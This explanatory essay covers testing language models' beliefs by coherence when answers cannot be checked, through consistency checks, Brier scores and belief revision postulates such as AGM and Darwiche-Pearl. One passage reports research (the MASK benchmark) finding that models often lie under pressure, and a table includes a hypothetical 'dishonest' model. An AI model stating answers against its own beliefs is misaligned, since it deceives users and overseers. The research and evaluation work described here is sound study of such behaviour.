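# Testing language model beliefs by coherence, without ground truth

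## What it means to test a model's beliefs without an answer key

Coherence testing is a way to examine a language model when nobody can check its answers against the facts. The tester asks several related questions and checks whether the answers could all be right together. Logicians and philosophers have studied for decades what makes a person's opinions fit together and how those opinions should change when new information arrives. The branch of logic that studies such change is called belief revision theory. Whether its rules can also be used to test language models for truthfulness is a newer question that remains unsettled.

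One example forecasting question in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) is whether the Cavendish, the ordinary supermarket banana, will fall below half of the world's banana exports by 2035. Suppose a model puts the chance at 30 percent. A grower deciding what to plant would like to know now whether to trust that number, but the outcome is up to nine years away, and even then it will be weak evidence on whether 30 percent was a good estimate. Some answers can never be checked. Fluri and colleagues also asked models whether to grant suspects bail, and if a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody will find out whether that person would have offended again on release.

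These cases lack ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the model under test. Expert opinion, the obvious substitute, is no longer a safe one for forecasting, because the experts may be no better than the model they are grading. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. That comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute projects forward. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more direct contest with a similar result, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance.

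Testers can also ask about past events, whose outcomes they already know. But Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that the outcome may be in the model's training text, and that some questions, such as those about pandemics before 2020, have no useful precedent. So they built a set of 3,000 checks that testers can use today to score the coherence of forecasts that resolve in 2028.

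### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text a user types. The context is all the text the model takes in at that point, including the prompt, any standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in.

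Testers rely on separate sessions, each with a fresh context, to keep a model from seeing its other answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for probabilities about stock returns and, in their basic set-up, put every question in its own session. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all.) They used separate sessions to mimic ordinary use, where related questions reach a model from different people at different times.

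Since picking tokens involves chance, the same prompt can produce different answers, and testers often sample repeatedly to see how much they vary. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts, because the number of requests a server handles at once slightly alters the arithmetic. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birthplace in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so a tester who counted every difference in wording as a difference in belief would have recorded a false contradiction.

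### Belief and credence

For testing, a belief can be just the answer a model gives when asked plainly, with nothing in the prompt that gives it a reason to answer otherwise. A credence is the strength of a belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

A tester can ask a model to state its credence as a number, ask it a yes-or-no question many times and count the answers, or use its next-token probabilities directly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used the third method. They trained a small model to correct another system's forecasts, and took the small model's forecast to be the probability of the token "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The three methods may give different results. A next-token probability primarily measures how likely a word is to come next, and it measures confidence in a claim only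 if the question is well chosen.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a stricter notion of belief in *The MASK Benchmark*, which tests whether models lie under pressure. They ask about a fact three times in neutral wording and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record the model as having no belief on the point. This rule is sensible for catching lies, since a model can hardly contradict a belief it doesn't have. It would be useless for testing coherence, because it excludes the incoherent cases before the test begins. Andrews and Sarkar keep to the looser notion and treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense, and whether such a sense exists is disputed.

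### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and coherence

A model is truthful to the extent that its statements are true, and honest to the extent that they match its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean how well a model's beliefs match ground truth, regardless of what it states. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same distinctions with an AI system that calls something in the sky a bird. The system is truthful if the thing is a bird and honest if it believes the thing is a bird. The paper uses "undeluded" for a system whose beliefs are true.

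Beliefs or answers are coherent if they satisfy all the formal constraints on how they relate to one another: they don't contradict each other, they respect what follows from them, they obey the rules of probability, and they change in an orderly way when evidence comes in. Consistency, in the narrow sense, means only that they don't contradict each other, but the field uses the word more loosely. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency.

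An example shows how the four properties differ. A tester asks four models which city is the capital of Australia and whether the capital is in New South Wales. The correct answers are Canberra and no. Assume all four models place Sydney in New South Wales and Canberra outside it.

| Model | Beliefs | Stated answers | Accurate | Honest | Truthful | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Sydney, yes | Sydney, yes | no | yes | no | yes |
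| Dishonest | Canberra, no | Sydney, yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mistaken and dishonest | Sydney, yes | Canberra, no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Muddled | Canberra, yes | Canberra, yes | half | yes | half | no |

The tester normally sees only the stated answers. Comparing each model's answers with one another would flag the muddled model and pass the other three, even though the muddled model got one answer right and two of the other three got none right.

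Honesty and accuracy are distinct in real models too. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, partly because people can judge it without settling what an AI system believes. They still need to know the facts, however. Coherence is attractive because a tester can examine it without knowing the facts or looking inside the model, using only the model's answers and the logical relations between the questions.

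### The general form of a consistency check

Fluri and colleagues put the idea in a general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which exist but which nobody needs to know. A consistency check consists of a relation P among the questions and a relation Q among the answers, such that

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) must hold.

The tester confirms P, collects the model's own answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and looks at whether they satisfy Q.

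Their example was the 2026 football World Cup. Suppose that before the tournament a model gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning. A team must survive the group stage to win, so the model should have given Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving it. Here P is the fact that Argentina can't win without surviving the group stage, and Q is the requirement that the probability of winning be no higher than the probability of surviving. Checking this requires knowing the rules of the competition, but not having an opinion about Argentina's players.

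If the model had answered 40 percent to the second question, at least one of the two forecasts would have to be wrong, though the check doesn't show which. A forecast of 50 percent isn't refuted when the event fails to happen, so "wrong" here means that no single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes could yield both numbers. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Fluri and colleagues compare their method to looking for bugs in software, where finding none doesn't mean there are none.

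Forecasts also vary slightly from run to run, so testers tolerate small inconsistencies. Paleka and colleagues set their threshold at roughly the point where a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 110 percent (for example, 50 percent and 60 percent).

### Rewording, entailment and new evidence

The simplest test is to reword a question. The tester asks whether the Cavendish will fall below half of world banana exports by 2035, and the model answers 30 percent. In a fresh session, the tester asks whether the Cavendish's contribution to the world's banana exports will drop under 50 percent before 2035, and the model answers 45 percent. The answers should match if the two questions mean the same thing, but a strict reader could object that "by 2035" includes events during 2035 and "before 2035" does not. The wordings follow a pair printed by Fluri and colleagues, who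 checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some unsound pairs may remain.

Entailment means that one claim follows from another, as in an election example from Yuan and colleagues. A model might put the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 percent of the vote at 0.55 and, when asked separately, the chance of a win by at least 5 percent at 0.60. Each number seems reasonable alone, but they can't both be right, because every win by at least 5 percent is also a win by at least 1 percent. The same test works on yes-or-no answers. A model contradicts itself if it says the candidate will win by at least 5 percent but not by at least 1 percent.

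The probe with new evidence looks at change. Return to the bananas, and suppose the tester asks about a plant disease that might devastate the largest exporter's crop by 2030. The model gives the disease a probability of 0.4. It puts the chance of the Cavendish falling below half at 0.6 if the disease strikes and at 0.1 if it doesn't. Its overall credence should then be

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30,

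which agrees with the model's original answer of 30 percent. Paleka and colleagues include this calculation among their checks under the name "expected evidence". One thing it rules out is a forecaster whose credence would go up whichever way the news turned out.

So far the model has only answered hypothetical questions. It could pass all of those checks and still fail to update correctly on new evidence. To test this, the tester supplies a report that the disease has struck and asks about the Cavendish again. Conditionalization requires the new credence to equal the old credence conditional on the evidence, which is 0.6 here, provided the model accepts the report and learns nothing else relevant from it. Staying at 0.3 would fail the test, and so would jumping to 0.95.

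This probe needs more theory than the other two, because the tester needs rules for how beliefs should change to tell a good change from a bad one. When a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, something has gone wrong, but when it answers "no" before a piece of news and "yes" after, it may have responded correctly. Ren and colleagues' honesty test excludes prompts that claim new evidence because such a prompt may change the belief itself, in which case a changed answer is not a lie.

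### The Brier score

Once outcomes are known, forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. For n forecasts p₁, …, pₙ with outcomes Y₁, …, Yₙ, the score is (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)². Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

The World Cup example has since resolved. Argentina survived the group stage and reached the final, where it lost 1–0 to Spain, as Michigan Public reported in *Spain is the 2026 World Cup champion* (2026). The outcome for "Argentina wins" is therefore 0 and for "Argentina survives the group stage" 1. Compare the incoherent forecaster who gave these events 0.5 and 0.4 with a coherent one, also invented, who gave 0.9 to both:

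- Incoherent: ((0.5 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)²) / 2 = (0.25 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.305
- Coherent: ((0.9 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)²) / 2 = (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41

The incoherent forecaster did better. Two linked questions about one tournament are too few to establish much about anyone's skill, but they show that coherence and accuracy are different. Neither forecaster beat 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question, which Paleka and colleagues treat as random guessing. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of someone who is perfectly coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

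People disagree about how much coherence matters when outcomes are years away or will never come. Some hold that the right standard for a model's beliefs is formal revision theory, including the AGM postulates that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. A more modest claim is that incoherence reveals error, whether or not the full theory is the right standard. An objection to both views is that coherence cannot establish truth, since a false account of the world can also be coherent. The most radical doubt is that a model may have no single set of beliefs to test, only answers that change with how the question is asked.

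## What belief revision theory demands, and the case for using it as the standard

The AGM postulates, a short list of rules for how beliefs should change, give the strictest account of coherent belief. They are named after the initials of their three authors. Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences. Their approach became the dominant one in belief revision, according to *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey by Almeida and Casals (2026).

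### Belief sets and three kinds of change

The theory represents beliefs as sentences. A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it must be true whenever all the sentences in the set are, and Cn(X) is the set of all consequences of X. A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K).

In an example from Liberatore's *Iterated belief revision* (2025), someone believes that the sun will shine today and that the beachfront restaurant is open. Her belief set therefore also contains "the sun will shine or the restaurant has burned down", along with endless other sentences she has never considered. Nobody works out all the consequences of her beliefs. For this reason the philosopher Isaac Levi, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, took a belief set to contain what a person is committed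 to believing, which is more than she actively believes. (Whether a truthful model should answer for all such commitments is a dispute of its own.)

A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, written K+A, adds the sentence A and everything that follows from it together with K. It removes nothing, so K+A = Cn(K ∪ {A}).
- Contraction, written K÷A, removes A without adding its negation. The beachgoer stops believing that the restaurant is open but doesn't conclude that it is closed.
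- Revision, written K\*A, adds A and gives up whatever has to go to keep the beliefs consistent.

Revising a belief set K by A usually means contracting K by ¬A to remove any conflict with A, then expanding the result by A. Logicians call this the Levi identity, K\*A = (K÷¬A)+A.

The hard part of revising beliefs is choosing which to give up. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999) describes someone who believes that one country, Saturnia, is hot and another, Urania, is cold, and then learns that their climates are very similar. That person must give up one of the two beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. The AGM postulates don't either, though they restrict how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that has beliefs, may choose.

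### The eight postulates as tests

A tester can sample a model's belief set by asking it questions, but can't read the set directly. Suppose the model may answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". A "yes" to C puts C in the belief set, a "no" puts its negation there, and "can't tell" leaves both out. Answers given in a fresh session sample K. To sample K\*A, the tester starts another session, gives the model a report that A is true from a source it has every reason to trust, and then asks the same questions.

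No session samples K+A directly, but the tester can check whether it contains a sentence C by asking the model, before the report, whether "A is false or C is true" holds. This works because C belongs to K+A exactly when K contains that sentence.

Belief revision applies when someone learns something new about a situation that has not changed. Suppose someone knows there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she hears that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. But if she hears that somebody has just put a book there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there already. Logicians call a change of belief that follows a change in the world "updating", and it has its own rules.

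The first six postulates below are basic and the last two are supplementary. The numbering is standard, and the names come from the Stanford Encyclopedia.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| K\*1 Closure | K\*A = Cn(K\*A) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. | Report A. If the model answers yes to B and to "B is false or C is true", it must answer yes to C. |
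| K\*2 Success | A ∈ K\*A | The agent believes the news. | Report A, then ask whether A is true. The answer must be yes. |
| K\*3 Inclusion | K\*A ⊆ K+A | The agent adopts nothing beyond the old beliefs, the news and what follows from them together. | Report A and note a yes to C. In a session without the report, the model must answer yes to "A is false or C is true". |
| K\*4 Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K+A ⊆ K\*A | If the news doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent gives none of them up. | In a session without the report, ask whether A is true. Unless the answer is no, every yes in that session must still be a yes after a report of A. |
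| K\*5 Consistency | If A is consistent, so is K\*A | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself. | Report A. It must be possible for all the model's answers to be true together. |
| K\*6 Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K\*A = K\*B | The wording of the news makes no difference. | Report A in one session and B in another. The answers must match. |
| K\*7 Superexpansion | K\*(A∧B) ⊆ (K\*A)+B | Beliefs after learning A and B together must follow from B plus the beliefs after learning A alone. | Report "A and B" and note a yes to C. In a session with a report of A alone, the model must answer yes to "B is false or C is true". |
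| K\*8 Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K\*A, then (K\*A)+B ⊆ K\*(A∧B) | If the beliefs after learning A leave room for B, they survive when the agent learns A and B together. | Report A alone. Unless the model then denies B, every yes must still be a yes in a session with the report "A and B". |

Success is the most controversial of the eight postulates, because a sensible agent may refuse to believe an incredible report. Extensionality resembles the rewording test for questions, except that the tester rewords the news instead of the questions.

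Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that the supplementary postulates, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, generalize Inclusion and Vacuity. Let A be a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't". Learning it changes nothing, so K\*A is K. Superexpansion then reduces to K\*B ⊆ K+B, which is Inclusion, and Subexpansion reduces to Vacuity in the same way. The two postulates also link an agent's responses to different pieces of information.

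### Grove's ranking of possible worlds

In 1988 the logician Adam Grove found a simple model that is equivalent to all eight postulates together. In this model, an agent ranks all possible worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed. A possible world specifies, for every basic sentence, whether it is true or false. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. When it learns A, it sets aside every world where A is false and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that remain.

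Write [A] for the set of worlds where A is true and ≤ for the agent's ranking. The rule is then

[K\*A] = min([A], ≤).

Grove drew the ranks as concentric spheres around the agent's present beliefs. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon later stated the result, a representation theorem, in terms of rankings, and Aravanis (2025) uses this form in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*. An agent satisfies all eight postulates exactly when each belief set K has a ranking that puts only the K-worlds at the bottom and yields all the agent's revisions of K by this rule. The agent only has to revise as if it had these rankings, and need not store them.

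Liberatore's beachgoer shows how the rule works. There are two basic sentences, "the sun will shine" and "the restaurant is open", and so four worlds. The restaurant opens all year round and the forecast is sometimes wrong, so she would sooner give up the sun than the restaurant:

| Rank | Weather | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sunny | open |
| 1 | cloudy | open |
| 2 | sunny | closed |
| 3 | cloudy | closed |

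Suppose she learns that the restaurant is closed. Only the worlds at ranks 2 and 3 remain, and in the lower-ranked one it is sunny and the restaurant is closed. She therefore gives up her belief about lunch but still believes it is sunny.

Now suppose she instead learns something weaker, that it isn't both sunny and open. The worlds at ranks 1, 2 and 3 remain, and the lowest-ranked is cloudy and open. She still believes it's open but no longer believes it's sunny.

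"The restaurant is closed" is stronger news than "it isn't both sunny and open", because the first implies the second. Yet the beachgoer believes it is sunny when she hears the stronger news, and expects clouds when she hears only the weaker. A tester who assumed that stronger news can only add conclusions would mark this as a contradiction, although her revisions satisfy all eight postulates.

The theorem also shows how much the supplementary postulates rule out. Not counting rewordings, seven consistent pieces of news contradict "sunny and open", one for each non-empty set of the other three worlds. For each piece of news, the six basic postulates let the agent settle on any non-empty subset of the worlds it allows, independently of the agent's other choices. This gives one option for each of the three single worlds, three for each of the three pairs and seven for all three worlds together,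 or 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 ways to revise. All eight postulates together leave only 13, the number of ways to rank three worlds when ties are allowed.

So a tester who knows some of a model's revisions can predict others. If a model concludes "cloudy and open" when told "it isn't both sunny and open", it must also conclude that the restaurant is open when told only "it will be cloudy". Answering "closed" to the second report would violate Subexpansion, even though each answer would be acceptable on its own.

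### Repeated revision

Grove's rule produces new beliefs but no new ranking, so it doesn't determine how the agent should revise those beliefs when the next report arrives. If the second report, B, is compatible with what the agent believes after learning A, the eight postulates require that learning A and then B have the same result as learning "A and B" at once. They place almost no constraints on how the agent should respond to a second report that contradicts those beliefs.

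Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl illustrated this gap in the AGM postulates with a story, which *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) retells. We meet a woman who sounds smart and looks rich, and we believe she is both. We then get evidence that she isn't smart, but we still believe she is rich. Later we learn that the evidence was false and she is smart after all. It would be strange if we then stopped believing she is rich, but the postulates permit it.

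Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further postulates:

- DP1: if B entails A, then (K\*A)\*B = K\*B. A later report that includes everything in the earlier one makes the earlier one redundant.
- DP2: if B entails ¬A, then (K\*A)\*B = K\*B. A later report that contradicts the earlier one cancels it.
- DP3: if A ∈ K\*B, then A ∈ (K\*A)\*B. If B alone would have left the agent believing A, learning A beforehand can't prevent that.
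- DP4: if ¬A ∉ K\*B, then ¬A ∉ (K\*A)\*B. If B alone would not have made the agent reject A, learning A beforehand can't bring that about.

In the story, A is "she isn't smart" and B is "she is smart." DP2 requires our final beliefs to be those we would have had if we had heard only that she is smart. We already believed that, so hearing it would have changed nothing, and we should still believe she is rich. A tester can run the same sequence on a model by asking for its beliefs, reporting something false, then correcting the report and asking again.

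The postulates limit how an agent may reorder its ranking of worlds when it learns A. Worlds where A is true keep their order among themselves, and so do worlds where A is false. If a world where A is true ranked above one where A is false, it still does, and if the two were tied, the first doesn't drop below the second.

For these postulates, K has to stand for the agent's whole state, including the ranking. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* proves that DP2 is inconsistent with the basic postulates if K is only the belief set. Under Success and Closure, an agent that learns a contradiction comes to believe every sentence, whatever it believed before. DP2 then implies that learning a trivial truth restores the agent's original beliefs. A rule that works from the belief set alone can't restore them, because every agent that learns a contradiction ends up with the same belief set. Two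 sessions can leave a model with the same answers but different dispositions to revise them, so a tester has to keep track of what the model has already been told.

### The counterpart for credences

Belief sets have no room for degrees of confidence. For credences, the standard rule of change is conditionalization. An agent with credences p who learns s, and nothing else, should move to new credences p′ such that, for every statement x,

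p′(x) = p(x ∧ s) / p(s).

The probabilities of worlds where s is false drop to zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion until they add up to 1. When news is compatible with an agent's beliefs, Inclusion and Vacuity require a similar update to its belief set, in which the agent discards the worlds that the news rules out and keeps the rest.

A further constraint follows. Suppose an agent is about to learn whether s is true and will conditionalize on the answer. Its expected future credence in x is the average of the two possible new credences, weighted by how likely each is:

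p(s) · p(x ∧ s)/p(s) + p(¬s) · p(x ∧ ¬s)/p(¬s) = p(x ∧ s) + p(x ∧ ¬s) = p(x).

Expected future credence equals present credence, as in the banana forecast. The rule concerns the average, and it is easy to misapply by counting how often credence rises or falls. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and is about to learn for certain whether the claim is true. It should expect a 90% chance that its credence will rise to 1 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0, so its expected credence is still 0.9.

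Conditionalization on s is undefined when p(s) = 0, because the formula divides by zero. Assigning small positive credences to unlikely statements helps only once, because an agent that has conditionalized on s gives it a credence of 1 and can never conditionalize on its negation. A model is in this position when it accepts a user's false report and then receives a correction. AGM is most useful here, since revision allows an agent to give up something it fully believed. The two theories are compatible, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2023 result by Sven Ove Hansson that uses probabilities with infinitely small differences. If full beliefs are the statements with a probability of 1 or infinitesimally less, then the possible changes in them in response to consistent new information are exactly the AGM revisions.

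### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

People paste documents into a language model's context, correct its mistakes and connect it to search engines. Its beliefs after receiving new information therefore matter at least as much as its earlier beliefs, and checking a fixed set of answers doesn't test the later ones.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's two separate beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same sentences follow from either pair, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set and would give the same answers to any questions about the party and Smith. Then both learn that the party won't support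 the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

A belief base is the set of sentences an agent holds in their own right, excluding those that merely follow from them. Abe and Bob have different belief bases with the same consequences. AGM, which works with belief sets, represents the difference by giving them different rankings of possible worlds. Among the worlds where the party withholds its support, Smith votes for the subsidy in the one Abe finds most plausible, but not in the one Bob does.

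Neither of them has made a mistake, but an agent can make mistakes that tests of its initial beliefs don't detect. A third agent, Carla, starts with the same answers as theirs. If she hears that the party "will not support" the subsidy, she expects Smith to vote for it. If she hears that the party "will withhold its support", she expects Smith not to. Carla passes every test of her initial beliefs but fails Extensionality, and the tester can find this out without knowing how Smith will vote.

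The representation theorem strengthens the case because it shows that an agent that satisfies the postulates gives up beliefs according to one stable priority ranking. If an agent violates them, no single ranking can account for its revisions. What it gives up then depends on which piece of news happens to expose a conflict, and for a language model that may be an accident of what the user typed.

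People often break the AGM postulates. Camargo replies that AGM describes rational revision, so these cases show that the revisions were irrational and don't refute the theory. Perfect compliance is unattainable anyway. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete, so in the worst cases the computing time of every known method grows unmanageably as the problem gets larger. A tester can still measure a model against this ideal by counting how often it falls short.

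That defence only works if the postulates are convincing, and Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision* that nobody can judge them in the abstract. One first has to say what it means for the agent to believe something, and whether it knows its observations to be true or merely believes them. If it knows them, it can never observe something and later observe the opposite, so a test that reports A and then ¬A makes no sense. If it merely believes them, it may reject a new observation that conflicts with its older beliefs. A user's message could be either kind of input, so a tester has to make clear in the prompt how far the model should trust the report before failing the model under the postulates. This makes tests harder to design, but it is no reason to give up testing how beliefs change.

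### What the postulates let through

A more serious problem is that the postulates are weakest when news contradicts what the agent believes, which is when revision is hardest. Vacuity doesn't apply, because it covers only compatible news. Inclusion applies but rules nothing out. If K contains ¬A, then K+A contains a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. K+A is therefore the whole language, which includes any set of new beliefs. The test in the table shows this. A model that believes the restaurant is open must answer yes to "the report that it is closed is false, or the moon is made of cheese", because it thinks the first half is true. If it then receives the report and concludes that the moon is made of cheese, it still satisfies Inclusion.

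The other seven postulates don't either. The representation theorem requires only that the agent rank worlds matching its present beliefs as most plausible. Among the worlds where the restaurant is closed, the agent may rank one where the moon is made of cheese as the most plausible.

The postulates permit an agent to forget unrelated beliefs, just as they permit it to invent new ones. Full meet revision adds compatible news in the normal way, but if the news contradicts anything the agent believes, the agent keeps only the news and what follows from it. Under this rule, a beachgoer who believed the restaurant was open and learned that it was closed would stop believing that it was sunny and that Paris is the capital of France. Full meet satisfies all eight postulates because it corresponds to a ranking in which all the worlds outside K are tied. Aravanis notes that the philosopher Hans Rott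 calls such revision "amnesic".

The Darwiche-Pearl postulates do rule out full meet revision, as Aravanis proves using a case with two basic sentences. In the beach example, suppose an agent that uses full meet learns that it is cloudy and the restaurant is open, and then learns that it is sunny. The second report contradicts the first, so DP2 requires the agent to believe again that it is sunny and the restaurant is open. Under full meet, the agent believes only that it is sunny and has no view on whether the restaurant is open, although neither report gave it a reason to doubt that. A tester who gives the agent only one report would not detect this failure.

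### Relevance, and a conflict among the repairs

Parikh proposed a relevance condition that rules out such losses directly. In his example, learning that he was wrong about where his children are should not change his views on an election in India. Formally, suppose K = Cn(X, Y), where X and Y have no basic sentences in common, and the news concerns only the subject matter of X. The agent must then revise the X part by itself and keep Y unchanged.

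Parikh proved that the condition is compatible with the six basic postulates. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) shows how to modify AGM's standard construction of revision so that it always meets the condition. A rule by the computer scientist Mukesh Dalal satisfies the condition and all eight postulates. It ranks each world by how many basic sentences differ in truth value between that world and the nearest one that fits the agent's beliefs. Under this rule, a beachgoer who learns that the restaurant is closed still believes it is sunny, because changing one sentence is enough to accommodate the news.

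A tester can apply the condition by asking the model unrelated questions before and after a report. Which questions are unrelated depends on the model's other beliefs. If someone believes that Susan is beautiful and Barbara is rich, learning that Susan isn't beautiful shouldn't change their belief about Barbara. But if they also believe that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, they may reasonably doubt that Barbara is rich. The tester would therefore need to know which connections the model believes in. The choice of basic sentences also matters, and ordinary English has no list of them.

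The repairs also conflict with one another. Aravanis and colleagues proved that no AGM revision rule can satisfy the relevance condition together with any one of the four Darwiche-Pearl postulates. The beachgoer example shows the conflict with DP2. She first believes that it is sunny and the restaurant is open. She learns that it is cloudy and the restaurant is open, and then that the restaurant is closed. Under the relevance condition, she should still believe it is cloudy, because the last report concerns only the restaurant. But the last report contradicts the earlier one as a whole, so DP2 requires the beliefs she would have had if she had heard only that the restaurant was closed. Under the relevance condition, those beliefs are that it is sunny and the restaurant is closed, so she would have to believe that it is both cloudy and sunny.

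Most people would keep the belief about the clouds. DP2 discards a whole report when later information contradicts any part of it, which suits the story of the smart woman but not a weather report with a restaurant tip attached. Belief revision theory therefore doesn't provide a single standard that a model could meet in full. A tester who goes beyond the eight postulates has to choose between reasonable additions and defend the choice.

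Even the eight postulates have critics. Parikh leaves out the supplementary pair because he sees no strong intuition behind them, and his objection to Superexpansion also applies to the beach example. Someone who believes that it is sunny and that the restaurant is open might lose confidence in both beliefs when she hears that they aren't both true. If she then hears that it is sunny or the restaurant is closed, she can infer that the restaurant is closed, but she has no view on whether it is sunny. The two reports together are logically equivalent to "the restaurant is closed", and if she had heard only that, she would still believe it is sunny. Superexpansion forbids her to keep that belief in one case and lose it in the other. A defender can reply that her doubts were inconsistent. If a cloudy day with the restaurant closed seemed as plausible as a sunny one after the first report, it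 should still seem so when she hears only that the restaurant is closed. A model that fails this test has done something questionable, but the failure is much weaker evidence of a fault than saying yes to both C and its negation.

### The dispute over Recovery

The most debated postulate in the field is Recovery, which concerns contraction. It requires that K ⊆ (K÷A)+A, so an agent who gives up A and later regains it also regains every other belief it lost in giving up A. This seems right for someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it.

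Recovery seems wrong in another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When she discovers that the book is a novel, she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery she must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for this was the novel. Contraction on belief bases avoids this result, but nobody has yet found a plausible contraction on belief sets that does not satisfy Recovery.

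The dispute matters for experiments such as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), which withdraws the evidence for a belief to see whether a model still holds it. A tester who later restores part of the evidence shouldn't penalize a model for failing to return to every old conclusion. The eight revision postulates don't mention contraction, so tests of revision can proceed without settling the dispute.

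### Two compliant rules that differ in reaching the truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that belief revision theory is concerned with consistency rather than truthfulness. A model could pass every test by following either natural revision or lexicographic revision, since both rules satisfy the eight AGM postulates and the four by Darwiche and Pearl, applied to whole belief states. On learning A, natural revision moves only the most plausible worlds where A is true to the front of the ranking and leaves the rest in order, while lexicographic revision moves every world where A is true ahead of all the others.

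Darwiche and Pearl describe seeing a strange animal that looks like a bird. As it comes closer we see that it is red, and then an expert tells us that it isn't a bird. Under natural revision we stop believing that it is red, because seeing the colour promoted only the worlds where the animal is a red bird. Lexicographic revision also promotes the worlds where it is red but not a bird, so we still believe that it is red.

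The difference affects learning in general. Aravanis cites work by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets on whether agents that receive a stream of observations eventually settle on the truth. Under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision reaches the truth whenever any learning method could, while natural revision sometimes fails to. So two models could score perfectly on all twelve postulates and receive the same true reports, yet only one might ever reach the truth.

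## The case that incoherent answers reveal error

A tester can reject most of belief revision theory and still use coherence to find mistakes. True statements never contradict one another, so a set of answers that can't all be true must contain a false one. This more modest argument doesn't depend on any claim about how a rational agent ought to think.

### From a failed check to a wrong answer

A consistency check pairs a relation P among questions with a relation Q that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. If P holds and a model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of those answers is wrong, however capable the model is.

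Fluri and colleagues applied the argument to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. People can't reliably judge its evaluation of a hard position. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change either side's chances, so the evaluation should stay the same. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations before and after these changes, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent of positions and by more than 0.75 in 0.02 percent.

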